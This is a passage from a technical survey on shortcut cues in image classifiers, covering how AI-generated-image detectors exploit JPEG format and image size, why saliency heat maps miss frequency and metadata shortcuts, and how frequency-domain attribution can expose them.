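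Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage, each on images from one generator, and tested them on images from all eight. When they compressed the test images at quality 95, a barely visible change, average accuracy fell to 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all the errors were generated images that the detectors labelled real.

A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney treated JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph. It correctly labelled as real 80.5% of a set of face photographs stored without JPEG compression. When the researchers compressed the same photographs, the figure rose to 94.8% at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. Compression could not have caused this rise by erasing a generator's marks, because real photographs have none.

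JPEG compression can't have been the only cue. Every generated image in GenImage is a PNG file, so a detector that checked only for JPEG compression would score almost perfectly on all eight generators. But detectors trained on three of the generators averaged only 71.7% across the eight. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that some generators imitate the compression marks in their training images, and that the detectors learned to tell genuine marks from imitations, an ability that may not carry over to another generator.

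The first remedy was to train only on photographs saved at quality 96 and to compress the generated images to the same quality. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators.

| Quality of test images | Original training set | Matched compression |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| 80 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| 60 | 50.6 | 55.1 |

The detectors improved, though at quality 60 they were still close to guessing.

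Image size was another cue. Even after this remedy, detectors made more mistakes on photographs that were about as large as the generated images they had trained on. The researchers then matched size too, using three generators that produce images of 512 by 512 pixels and photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. Although this reduced the training set from 320,000 images to about 75,000, average accuracy over the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer.

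These gains don't come from size alone, because the researchers also balanced the subjects of the pictures, changed the cropping and compressed the PNG test images. Matching compression without the other changes had improved accuracy on other generators only slightly. One score fell by about 7 points, for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, presumably because the two generators produce images of the same size and size had been helping the detectors.

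### Telling a generator's mark from a format cue

A practical test is to give photographs and generated images the same size, save each image once with the same JPEG setting, and see whether the cue survives. A cue that came only from the file format will disappear, while traces left by the generator will survive unless the compression is strong enough to erase them. Grommelt and colleagues' experiments show that changing only one group is also informative. The table gives the expected results for a detector that uses only one kind of cue.

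| Change to uncompressed test images | Detector that uses file format | Detector that uses generator marks |
|---|---|---|
| Compress only the generated images | Labels them real | May label them real if the marks are gone |
| Compress only the photographs | Labels more of them real | Changes little |
| Compress both the same way | Falls to guessing | Loses only what compression erases |

The rule works best if neither the photographs nor the generated images have been saved as JPEGs before. Saving all of GenImage at quality 95 compresses the photographs twice and the generated images once, and the earlier compression leaves traces (see the section on file metadata). Grommelt and colleagues make the same objection to random JPEG compression during training, a common way to make detectors more robust. Random compression makes the two groups more alike but doesn't equalise them.

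Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested the effect of matching file formats on detectors that use ready-made networks and learn nothing from labelled examples. Saving 1,500 GenImage images at JPEG quality 95 changed the AUC by at most 0.01, which makes sense because these detectors had no chance to learn the dataset's format cue. But the format mismatch between photographs and generated images still distorted the robustness test. One detector's AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 under strong compression, which made compression appear to help. Zhou and Wang explain that the extra compression at first did less damage to photographs that were already JPEG files. When both groups started at quality 95, the rise halved, and nearly all of what remained came from one generator.

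*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) uses a simpler check, comparing a detector's results on collections of compressed photographs with its results on uncompressed ones.

Size is harder to equalise than compression. Synthbuster, a collection of images from nine generators and the photographs that inspired them, avoids the JPEG problem, but its photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide. Pandey compared two detectors on Synthbuster. One was 4.4 percentage points ahead of the other when Pandey shrank the photographs to the size of the generated images, but 9.7 points behind when Pandey cropped them instead. Neither method changes only the size, because shrinking alters fine detail and cropping removes most of the scene.

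In Chameleon, a benchmark of images collected from the web, Pandey found that every photograph is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only 1 of the 11,170 generated images is. A program that checked only whether an image was 500 pixels wide would classify almost all of them correctly.

A cue that remains after real and generated images are encoded the same way may still be a shortcut. Grommelt and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION images, while GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet, so a detector might learn the difference in style between the two collections.

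### Training on matched pairs

One way to remove differences in content is to make each generated image from a photograph in the training set. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, started with 51,517 photographs and compared several ways of making the generated versions: giving a generator a written description of the photograph, passing the photograph through an autoencoder, or having Stable Diffusion 2.1 regenerate the whole picture with the same content. They supplemented the regenerated pictures with versions that had a replaced object, some of which kept the original background pixels.

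A version of DINOv2 was trained on each set and tested on images from seven generators and three social networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on photographs and accuracy on generated images.

| Generated training images | AUC | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From a description | 0.935 | 61.9 |
| Autoencoder copies | 0.946 | 80.7 |
| Regenerated | 0.947 | 81.4 |
| Regenerated, plus replaced objects | 0.980 | 92.2 |
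| The same, with more replacements and alterations | 0.993 | 96.4 |

Switching from descriptions to autoencoder copies raised balanced accuracy by 19 points but barely changed the AUC. The first detector already ranked most generated images above most photographs, so its main problem was a cut-off that didn't suit new collections. The replaced objects also improved the ranking.

Guillaro and colleagues compared the final detector with fifteen published detectors on the ten test sets. It averaged 96.3%, while the best of the others reached 75.6%. On a version of GenImage with matched compression, it scored 89.3%, ten points above the next best. The detectors differ in design as well as training data, but the data clearly matter. RINE, one of the published detectors, rose from 65.0% to 83.2% when the researchers trained it on their images.

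Another detector, NPR, scored 87% on one collection but only 0.6% on images from DALL·E 3 and the matching photographs. Guessing would give 50%, so NPR separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped their labels. A cue that reverses between collections is unlikely to be a sign of generation, and Guillaro and colleagues suspect that NPR exploits biases in the datasets.

Matched pairs can introduce a narrower bias. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues that the marks in such a training set come mostly from the process that made the copies, so it adds copies made by a different kind of network to the training set. Guillaro and colleagues likewise expect their detector to fail on a future generator that works in a completely different way.

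Autoencoder copies are also slightly blurred, so a detector could learn to treat blurry images as fake. Pandey's training set therefore includes a blurred version of each photograph, labelled real, that differs from the original by the same measured amount as the autoencoder copy. All three images are compressed with the same JPEG setting. Trained without any images from a generator, this detector caught 87.5% of GenImage's generated images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, slightly more than one trained on 162,000 generated images.

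### Recompressed and shared images

Images on social networks have often been resized and compressed several times. Guillaro and colleagues collected 1,400 copies of viral images, both real and generated, and measured how detectors' accuracy changed with the time since each image first appeared. Accuracy dropped after a single day. Most rival detectors then stayed below 70%, while theirs still averaged about 92% after many days.

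Detectors still show large losses in more recent tests. Pandey's detectors lost between 19 and 27 percentage points after one resize followed by a JPEG save, or after a mild blur. A detector based on the final layer of DINOv3, which mostly describes the picture's content, lost at most 8. *RA-Det* (2026) also reports that even mild compression, at quality settings of 85 to 95, caused larger losses for NPR and another detector of fine traces than for methods built on pretrained encoders. This robustness doesn't prove that a detector uses the right cue, because differences in subject or style also survive compression.

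Detection accuracy varies widely across newer generators. *DailyBench* (2026) trained detectors on images from one generator, Qwen-Image, and tested them on images compressed at quality 50. Its own detector correctly classified 73.8% of the images in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test, 81.7% in the FLUX.2 test, 84.7% in the Z-Image test, and nearly all in the Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image tests.

The old mismatch in file formats persists. *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of posters, screenshots and other images with text, stores its GPT-Image-2 pictures as PNG files but some of its real images as JPEG files. NPR had the best overall score, and JPEG compression hurt its performance more than the other alterations did. Both results would be expected if NPR relied on a format cue, but compression could equally have erased genuine traces of image generation. The same doubt applies to the compression-sensitive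 encoders that Stojnić and colleagues tested as detectors.

*Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes that existing remedies treat each online copy of an image separately, although some copies retain more of the original traces than others. Its dataset, ReWIND, therefore groups near-duplicate copies. Pandey instead combined the autoencoder-based detector with the content-based one, and the combination did better than the content-based detector alone on all three benchmarks tested.

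## Why heat maps over the image miss these shortcuts

Developers who suspect a shortcut often look at a heat map, which scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a prediction. Software usually overlays the scores on the picture as colours, with the most important places in red. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps to find one of the best-known shortcuts. They compared two classifiers that both did well on horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The maps for a neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the maps for an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted the lower left corner instead. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a printed source tag that was distinctive of that class.

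The researchers confirmed the finding by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the older model's prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that, in the extreme case, a map can expose such a flaw from a single test image. Test accuracy couldn't expose it, because the test photographs had tags too.

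The tag was easy to spot because it sat in one corner and clearly wasn't part of a horse. The neural network had a different, less obvious shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the borders, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only after a program grouped the maps by similarity. When they then changed the filling, the network's output changed strongly. A compression trace or a faint wave is even harder to spot because it covers the whole picture and may be invisible.

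### How the maps assign importance

The simplest heat map uses the gradient. For each pixel, it shows how much the class score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, such as a black picture. It changes the baseline into the image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the result by the pixel's total change. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains, the scores $\phi_i$ then add up to the difference in the model's output $F$ between the image $x$ and the baseline $\bar{x}$:

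$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x})$$

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network, where the picture has become a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where one learned pattern occurs. It computes a weight for each grid by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the grid's $Z$ cells, and then adds up the weighted grids:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

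ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map keeps only places that raise the score. Software then enlarges the map to fit the picture. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the grid has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. This is too coarse to separate the edges of individual fingers, let alone show stripes that repeat every four pixels.

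Other methods alter the image and record the change in the output. Occlusion covers one region at a time, often with a grey patch. RISE, described in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024), applies many random masks instead.

All these methods give one score to each place in the image. That suits a tag, but a frequency component runs through every pixel.

### A wave that decides the label

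The linear classifier from the section on faint patterns, which multiplies the picture by a template of the wave and adds up the results, shows how a map can mislead. As before, every cat picture contains a wave with an amplitude of one grey level, and no dog picture does. Divide the 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and suppose that the wave completes whole cycles within each patch. Everything else varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of $s$. In a patch of 256 pixels, the wave and the random variation then contribute

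$$\text{wave: } \frac{256}{2} = 128, \qquad \text{random variation: } s\sqrt{\frac{256}{2}} \approx 11.3\,s$$

Each patch therefore carries 128 of the cue's 25,088 units, or 0.51%, whether it shows the cat or the wall behind it.

Suppose the animal fills 39 patches with strong contrast ($s = 40$) and a smooth wall fills the other 157 ($s = 5$). The patch scores vary by about 453 units on the animal and 57 on the wall. The scores on the animal vary because its fur happens to line up with the template in some patches and run against it in others, which has nothing to do with the animal being a cat.

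For a linear classifier, covering a patch with flat grey lowers the total score by exactly that patch's score. Integrated gradients with a uniform baseline gives the same patch scores. In a typical cat picture, the highest patch on the animal scores about 1,100, while most wall patches score between 15 and 240. If the software colours the highest score bright red, the map shows a hot spot on the cat and an almost blank wall, and a developer would probably be satisfied with the map.

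But the wave determines the label, and most of it is on the wall. The table shows how well each part of the picture alone would separate cats from dogs.

| Part of the picture | Wave adds | Random variation | Separation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, 39 patches | 4,992 | 2,826 | 1.8 |
| Wall, 157 patches | 20,096 | 709 | 28.4 |
| Whole picture | 25,088 | 2,914 | 8.6 |

With a cut-off halfway between the two groups, the classifier misclassifies fewer than one picture in 100,000. Painting over the animal would reduce the error rate further. The heat map is brightest where the evidence is least reliable, because a patch's score mixes the cue with anything else in the patch that matches the template.

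Covering patches one at a time wouldn't reveal the shortcut either. The total in a cat picture averages 25,088 and the cut-off is 12,544, so covering even the strongest patch, which contributes 1,100 units, leaves the label unchanged.

A plain gradient map looks different. The gradient of a linear classifier is the template itself, which doesn't depend on the picture and has the same strength in every patch, so the map is uniform once averaged over patches. A developer who tries several methods might therefore see a hot spot on the cat with one and a featureless square with another, and would be tempted to trust the hot spot.

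The contrasts in this example are invented. Real pixels also resemble their neighbours, so fur interferes less with a very fine wave than the example assumes. A deep network might also learn to give less weight to patches with strong contrast. The example therefore shows only that a heat map can centre on the object even when the classifier has learned nothing about it.

### Metadata outside the picture

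Some models receive metadata as an extra input (see the section on file metadata). A heat map over the pixels cannot show how much that input matters, and the way software displays the map can hide how much the map leaves out.

Suppose a model's score for pneumonia is 5.0, of which 4.8 comes from a hospital code and 0.2 from the X-ray. Under the logistic formula, a score of 5.0 means a probability of 99.3%. Removing the X-ray's contribution lowers the probability to 99.2%, while removing the hospital code's lowers it to 55%. A heat map can only divide the 0.2 among parts of the image. If one patch of lung accounts for half of that, the software colours the patch bright red because 0.1 is the highest value on the map.

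In a second model, the whole 5.0 comes from the X-ray, spread across the image in the same proportions. The patch of lung now scores 2.5, but the rescaled map is identical. A radiologist comparing the two maps couldn't tell which model had barely used the X-ray.

Printing the unscaled values would help. With integrated gradients, if the hospital code stays the same in the baseline, the pixel scores must add up to 0.2, which is suspiciously small for a score of 5.0. A more direct solution is to score the code as an input too and show its score beside the map. Neither step helps if the metadata affected the image earlier, for example by determining how the software resized it, because the cue is then in the pixels.

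### Planted tags, stripes and blur

To measure how often maps reveal a shortcut, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three kinds of cue in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each marked a single class, such as one age group in the hand X-rays.

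The test for whether a model used a cue was to add the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. The model counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the marked class. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

The researchers then compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The detection measure compares the map of a shortcut model with an ideal map that marks only the cue, so a high value is good. The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a normal model and a shortcut model on the same images, all of which contain the cue. A high value there is bad, because a developer could mistake the normal model for the faulty one. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. (Guided backpropagation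 is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.)

| Measure and cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Detection, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

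The maps picked out the tag fairly well but not the blur. With blurred backgrounds, a shortcut model's map looked more like a normal model's map than like the correct answer. The maps also detected the tag better than the blur for knees and dogs, where blur detection scores never exceeded 0.35.

But another table in the same appendix compares the maps for blurred hand X-rays with the correct answer under a different name, and gives values from 0.49 to 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the difference. The low figures agree with their written conclusion that all the methods perform poorly on blur, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

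The blur is also an imperfect stand-in for a compression trace or a faint wave, because it was confined to the background and so had a location that a correct map could show. If maps fail on a cue that has a location, they would probably do worse on a cue that has none, but this experiment didn't test that. A gradient map made of scattered dots may also score badly against a solid background region even if all the dots fall inside it.

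Developers who don't know what they are looking for may only have images without the cue, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of shortcut and normal models on clean images. For hand X-ray models, with the tag as the shortcut, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. They conclude that maps don't reveal an unknown cue. The low values don't obviously support this, since they mean the maps did differ, but a developer normally has just one model and wouldn't know which kind of map to expect from a sound one.

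### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Some participants saw only the predictions. Others saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example pictures. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives the median answer to whether participants would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

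| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps helped a little, lowering the median rating for the shortcut model from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the middle of the scale and doesn't count as catching the fault. Only informed participants with TCAV tended to reject the model. TCAV requires the user to name the concept first, and in the separate measurements it performed poorly on blur even when the researchers tested for it explicitly.

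### Marks that stand out whether or not the model uses them

The false alarms suggest that a heat map may highlight a tag simply because it is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In another, half of each had the watermark, so it did not help distinguish cats from dogs. A third set had no watermarks.

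The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Clark and colleagues then applied five heat map methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, pixels in the marked area received about twice the average importance in all three kinds of network, including those trained on images without watermarks.

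Whether the test picture contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark, depending on the method. In a comparison of the two sets that contained watermarks, whether the watermark had predicted the label explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar-looking maps.

These scores could still be right in a narrow sense, because a strange mark can disturb a network that never learned to use it, and the output then does depend on those pixels. But Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers meant dark instead of bright, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information and accuracy barely changed, yet three of the five methods now mostly gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The maps therefore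 partly reflect the size of the pixel values.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the heat maps may have highlighted the horse tag only because it stood out. The original study offers some evidence against this, since the maps for its neural network highlighted the horse and rider instead. But that network was very different from the classifier whose maps highlighted the tag, so the maps might have differed for other reasons. The convincing evidence that the classifier relied on the tag is still the experiment that cut and pasted it.

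In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of a set of animal photographs and brightened half of a set of vehicle photographs. The networks learned this shortcut, and their AUC was 0.97 on similar test images but only 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class. Because the change affected every pixel, they measured how much importance each method gave to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned, even though darkness indicated "animal" just as reliably as brightness indicated "vehicle". Only deconvolution, another gradient method, gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright pictures, but only for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

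### Cues of known location and visibility

Clark and colleagues' networks could use both the animal and the watermark, so nobody knows how much importance the watermark should have received. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so that the original pictures gave no information about the labels. They then altered every picture with a positive label in one of five ways: blurring the outer part, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. A network could do better than chance only by using the altered region.

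They measured the share of a map's total importance that fell inside the region $R$ that the alteration could affect:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. For a network with near-perfect accuracy, the share should be close to 100%. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy, but none of the five methods consistently gave the right share. The best was SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of pixels. It placed 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. A random map would have placed 40% there.

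Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were, for example by setting the watermark in letters from 7 to 15 pixels high. A good map should mark whatever the network uses, however faint. SHAP gave more importance to watermarks in larger type, so it worked worst on the faint ones, which people most need help to find. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend with visibility.

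The maps often missed cases in which the network relied on the absence of a mark. If all positive pictures have a watermark, a network can recognise a negative picture by the lack of one, but that picture contains no mark to highlight. A map can still help if the mark always appears in the same place. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a network trained on car pictures with a small white square in the top left corner and cat pictures without one. On pictures with the square, the peak of the map fell on it in 96% of cases for a gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, the peak fell in the empty corner in 56% of cases for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM.

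A detector that labels a picture "generated" because it lacks JPEG traces also relies on an absence, but this absence isn't confined to one part of the image that a heat map could highlight. The measure used by Zhou and colleagues can't assess a heat map in this case. It calculates the share of importance that falls inside the altered region, so if the alteration affects the whole image, even a random map scores 100%.

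### Maps centred on the object

A heat map can centre on the object even when the background influences the prediction, as in a *Lost in Context* (2024) example where the map focuses on a sofa in a lakeside setting. Developers often judge a classifier sound if the map centres on the object and suspect a shortcut if it highlights the background, so they can miss such cases.

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. They made six datasets that differed only in background and camera angle. In three, each sign appeared in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and in the other three the surroundings were random. Within each group of three, the camera angle varied by different amounts.

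A network can use the area around a sign without relying on a shortcut. It may need to separate the sign from its surroundings to recognise the shape, or to check the border to judge the viewing angle. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that importance on the background can indicate complex properties of the training data and the task, not just how well the network has learned. So neither kind of map is enough to tell whether a network uses a shortcut.

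Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH and tested them on X-rays from the NIH and from hospitals in the USA and Vietnam, with 303,768 decisions per network. They measured how strongly each saliency map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest and checked whether this helped to predict errors. Adding this measure to a predictor based on the network's confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. For one network, maps focused on the right anatomy were associated with correct answers at one hospital and wrong answers at another. The study covers errors of every kind, not only those due to shortcuts, but it gives little reason to be reassured by a sensible-looking map.

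A neater heat map can be less accurate. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* compares Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, whose maps fitted tightly around the signer's fingers but described the network less well than Grad-CAM's broader maps. When the researchers gave the network only the area Grad-CAM++ had highlighted, its confidence fell by 97% on average, so it must have been using more than that area. Masked images also differ from those a network is used to processing, which may account for some of the fall.

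### What heat maps can still do

Heat maps are still useful. They depend on the network to some extent. In the sign-language study, replacing the weights of the last layers with random numbers made the maps almost uniform. Maps can also help researchers find a possible shortcut, as they did with the horse tag, and researchers can then test it by editing the image.

Covering a region can refute some hypotheses. If a developer suspects that a prediction depends on the hospital tag, but the prediction stays the same when the tag is covered, the suspicion is wrong for that picture. The network may still use the tag when it is there, because another cue could be enough on its own. The same test can refute the hypothesis that the classifier needs the object. In the example with the wave, cat pictures with all 39 animal patches greyed out still have an average score of 20,096, nearly 11 standard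 deviations above the cut-off. The classifier still labels them as cats, which someone who trusted the hot spot would not expect.

Comparing maps from several networks can reveal more than inspecting maps from one, as OSCAR did for reliance on a patient's sex in chest X-rays. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any planned method by training a model that is certain to use a known cue, then checking whether the method finds it. For frequency and metadata shortcuts, the planted cue should cover the whole image, because a method that finds a tag may still miss a wave.

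The strongest technical defence concerns the raw gradient, which may contain the wave even when nobody can see it. For the linear classifier, the gradient is the wave's template, pixel for pixel. The same holds for the earlier detector for waves of varying phase, which squares and adds the responses $R_1$ and $R_2$ of two templates. Its gradient at pixel $n$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f(n)}\big(R_1^2 + R_2^2\big) = 2R_1\cos\theta_n + 2R_2\sin\theta_n$$

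which is again a wave of the same frequency, with its crests where the picture's own wave has them.

The way a heat map is displayed usually destroys the stripes that would reveal a frequency shortcut. Grad-CAM averages them away in a coarse grid, and blurring or shrinking a gradient map to make it easier to read has the same effect. Taking absolute values, a common step, turns each trough into a crest and so doubles the stripes' frequency. SmoothGrad preserves the stripes when the model is linear, because it averages over noisy copies of the image rather than over neighbouring pixels.

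A deep network's gradient contains much more than the shortcut's pattern and changes from picture to picture, so a faint regular pattern could easily go unnoticed unless someone transforms the gradient into frequencies. Gradients can also fail to highlight the features behind a network's predictions. A 2021 study by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, found this problem in ordinarily trained networks but not in adversarially trained ones.

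## Tests that can expose a frequency or metadata shortcut

A heat map assigns each pixel a share of a prediction. Software can also assign shares to frequency components, so that a wave running through the whole picture gets a single score. These scores can point to a cue that nobody suspected. To test whether the model depends on that cue, a developer has to change the images, or carefully choose which ones to compare, and check how the predictions differ.

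### The gradient for each frequency component

The simplest frequency score comes from an ordinary gradient map. Take a row of $N$ pixels, and let $g_n$ be the gradient at pixel $n$, which is how fast the class score $S$ rises as that pixel gets brighter. The inverse Fourier transform writes the pixels as a sum of waves, where component $k$ has a real part $a_k$ and an imaginary part $b_k$:

$$f(n) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{k}\Big(a_k\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{N} - b_k\sin\frac{2\pi kn}{N}\Big)$$

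The first section put a factor of $1/N$ on this formula and none on the forward transform. Here each has $1/\sqrt N$. Raising $a_k$ slightly changes every pixel in proportion to the cosine. By the chain rule, the effect on the score is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's change times its gradient:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_n g_n\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{N}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial b_k} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_n g_n\sin\frac{2\pi kn}{N}$$

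Joining the two into one complex number gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k} + i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_n g_n\,e^{-2\pi i\,kn/N}$$

and the right-hand side is the Fourier transform of the gradient map. Transforming the map therefore gives the gradient for every frequency component without running the network again. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove that this works exactly only for unitary transforms, which preserve a picture's total energy. With the first section's scaling, every value is off by the same factor, which doesn't affect their ranking. In a real picture each wave also appears twice, as a component and its mirror image, so only about half of the values are free to vary, as *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) notes.

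A classifier might score the earlier row of eight pixels (100, 140, 100, 140 and so on) with weights of −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. Its gradient has the same size at every pixel, so a heat map of that size is uniform, but the gradient's transform has a single peak at $k=4$, the finest stripes. If a classifier uses only the third pixel, the heat map has one bright spot and the spectrum is flat. Heat maps are therefore poor at showing that a classifier relies on a wave, and frequency scores are equally poor at showing that it relies on a hospital tag.

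Krishnamachari and colleagues use the transformed gradient to profile a model's sensitivity across frequencies. They average the three colour channels, square the amplitudes, add them up in rings around the lowest frequency, and express each ring as a share of the total. Profiles averaged over 1,000 images showed that networks were consistently more sensitive to some frequencies than others, and that the pattern depended on the dataset, training method and network design. The profile leaves out average brightness, the harmful cue in the ground-surface photographs described earlier. Averaging the colour channels could also hide lens fringing, which shifts one channel relative to another.

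Krishnamachari and colleagues also propose penalizing sensitivity to chosen frequency bands during training. They report better accuracy on images whose frequency statistics differ from those of the training set. The developer has to choose the bands, so the penalty can suppress a suspected frequency shortcut but doesn't identify one.

### Dividing the score among frequencies

A gradient measures how the output would change if a component became stronger, which differs from how much the component contributed. For example, the linear wave detector from earlier sections has the same gradient for a dog picture without the wave as for a cat picture with it.

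*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how much each frequency contributes to a prediction. The method adds two steps in front of the network, one that transforms the input into frequencies and one that transforms it back. The predictions stay the same, but an explanation method can now score the frequencies produced by the first step.

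They mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed, so the total stays the same. If pixel $n$ has the value $x_n$ and ends up with relevance $R_n$, a component with amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$ gets

$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_n \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi_k\Big)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

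(The paper prints a minus sign before $\varphi_k$, but its own definitions lead to a plus.)

In the eight-pixel row, the stripe detector's score is 160, and the pixels' contributions alternate between −100 and +140. The formula assigns all 160 to the finest stripes and nothing to the average grey level. This is correct because the detector ignores a uniform change in brightness.

Vielhaben and colleagues planted the cues in their tests, though they worked with sound and heart recordings rather than images. In one test, a small network had to detect which of four waves were present in an artificial signal. Relevance propagation assigned 94% of the positive relevance to the right waves, compared with 51% for plain gradients. With strong noise, the figures fell to 80% and 46%. Integrated gradients did exactly as well as relevance propagation because the network was nearly linear, so the test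 can't show which of the two would be better for a deep network.

They also trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding noise to every recording of a zero. The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. Its relevance over time looked much like a normal network's, except for some relevance at the silent beginning and end of the recordings. Its relevance over frequency was clearly different and was concentrated below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

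Later methods for time series, such as FreqRISE and FLEXtime, learn or sample masks over frequencies. According to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), FreqRISE needs many random masks and often gives noisy maps, while FLEXtime avoids both problems but locates a cue only in frequency, not in time.

### Why transforming a finished heat map fails

Applying a Fourier transform to a heat map is valid when the map shows the raw gradient, but not when it shows each gradient multiplied by its pixel value. In the eight-pixel row, transforming the contributions −100, +140 and so on gives 160 for the average grey level and −960 for the stripes, when the true contributions are 0 and 160.

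Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Feature Attribution*, found such transformed maps highly unstable on ImageNet. Their own score starts the same way but then subtracts the amplitude that the component has in the picture:

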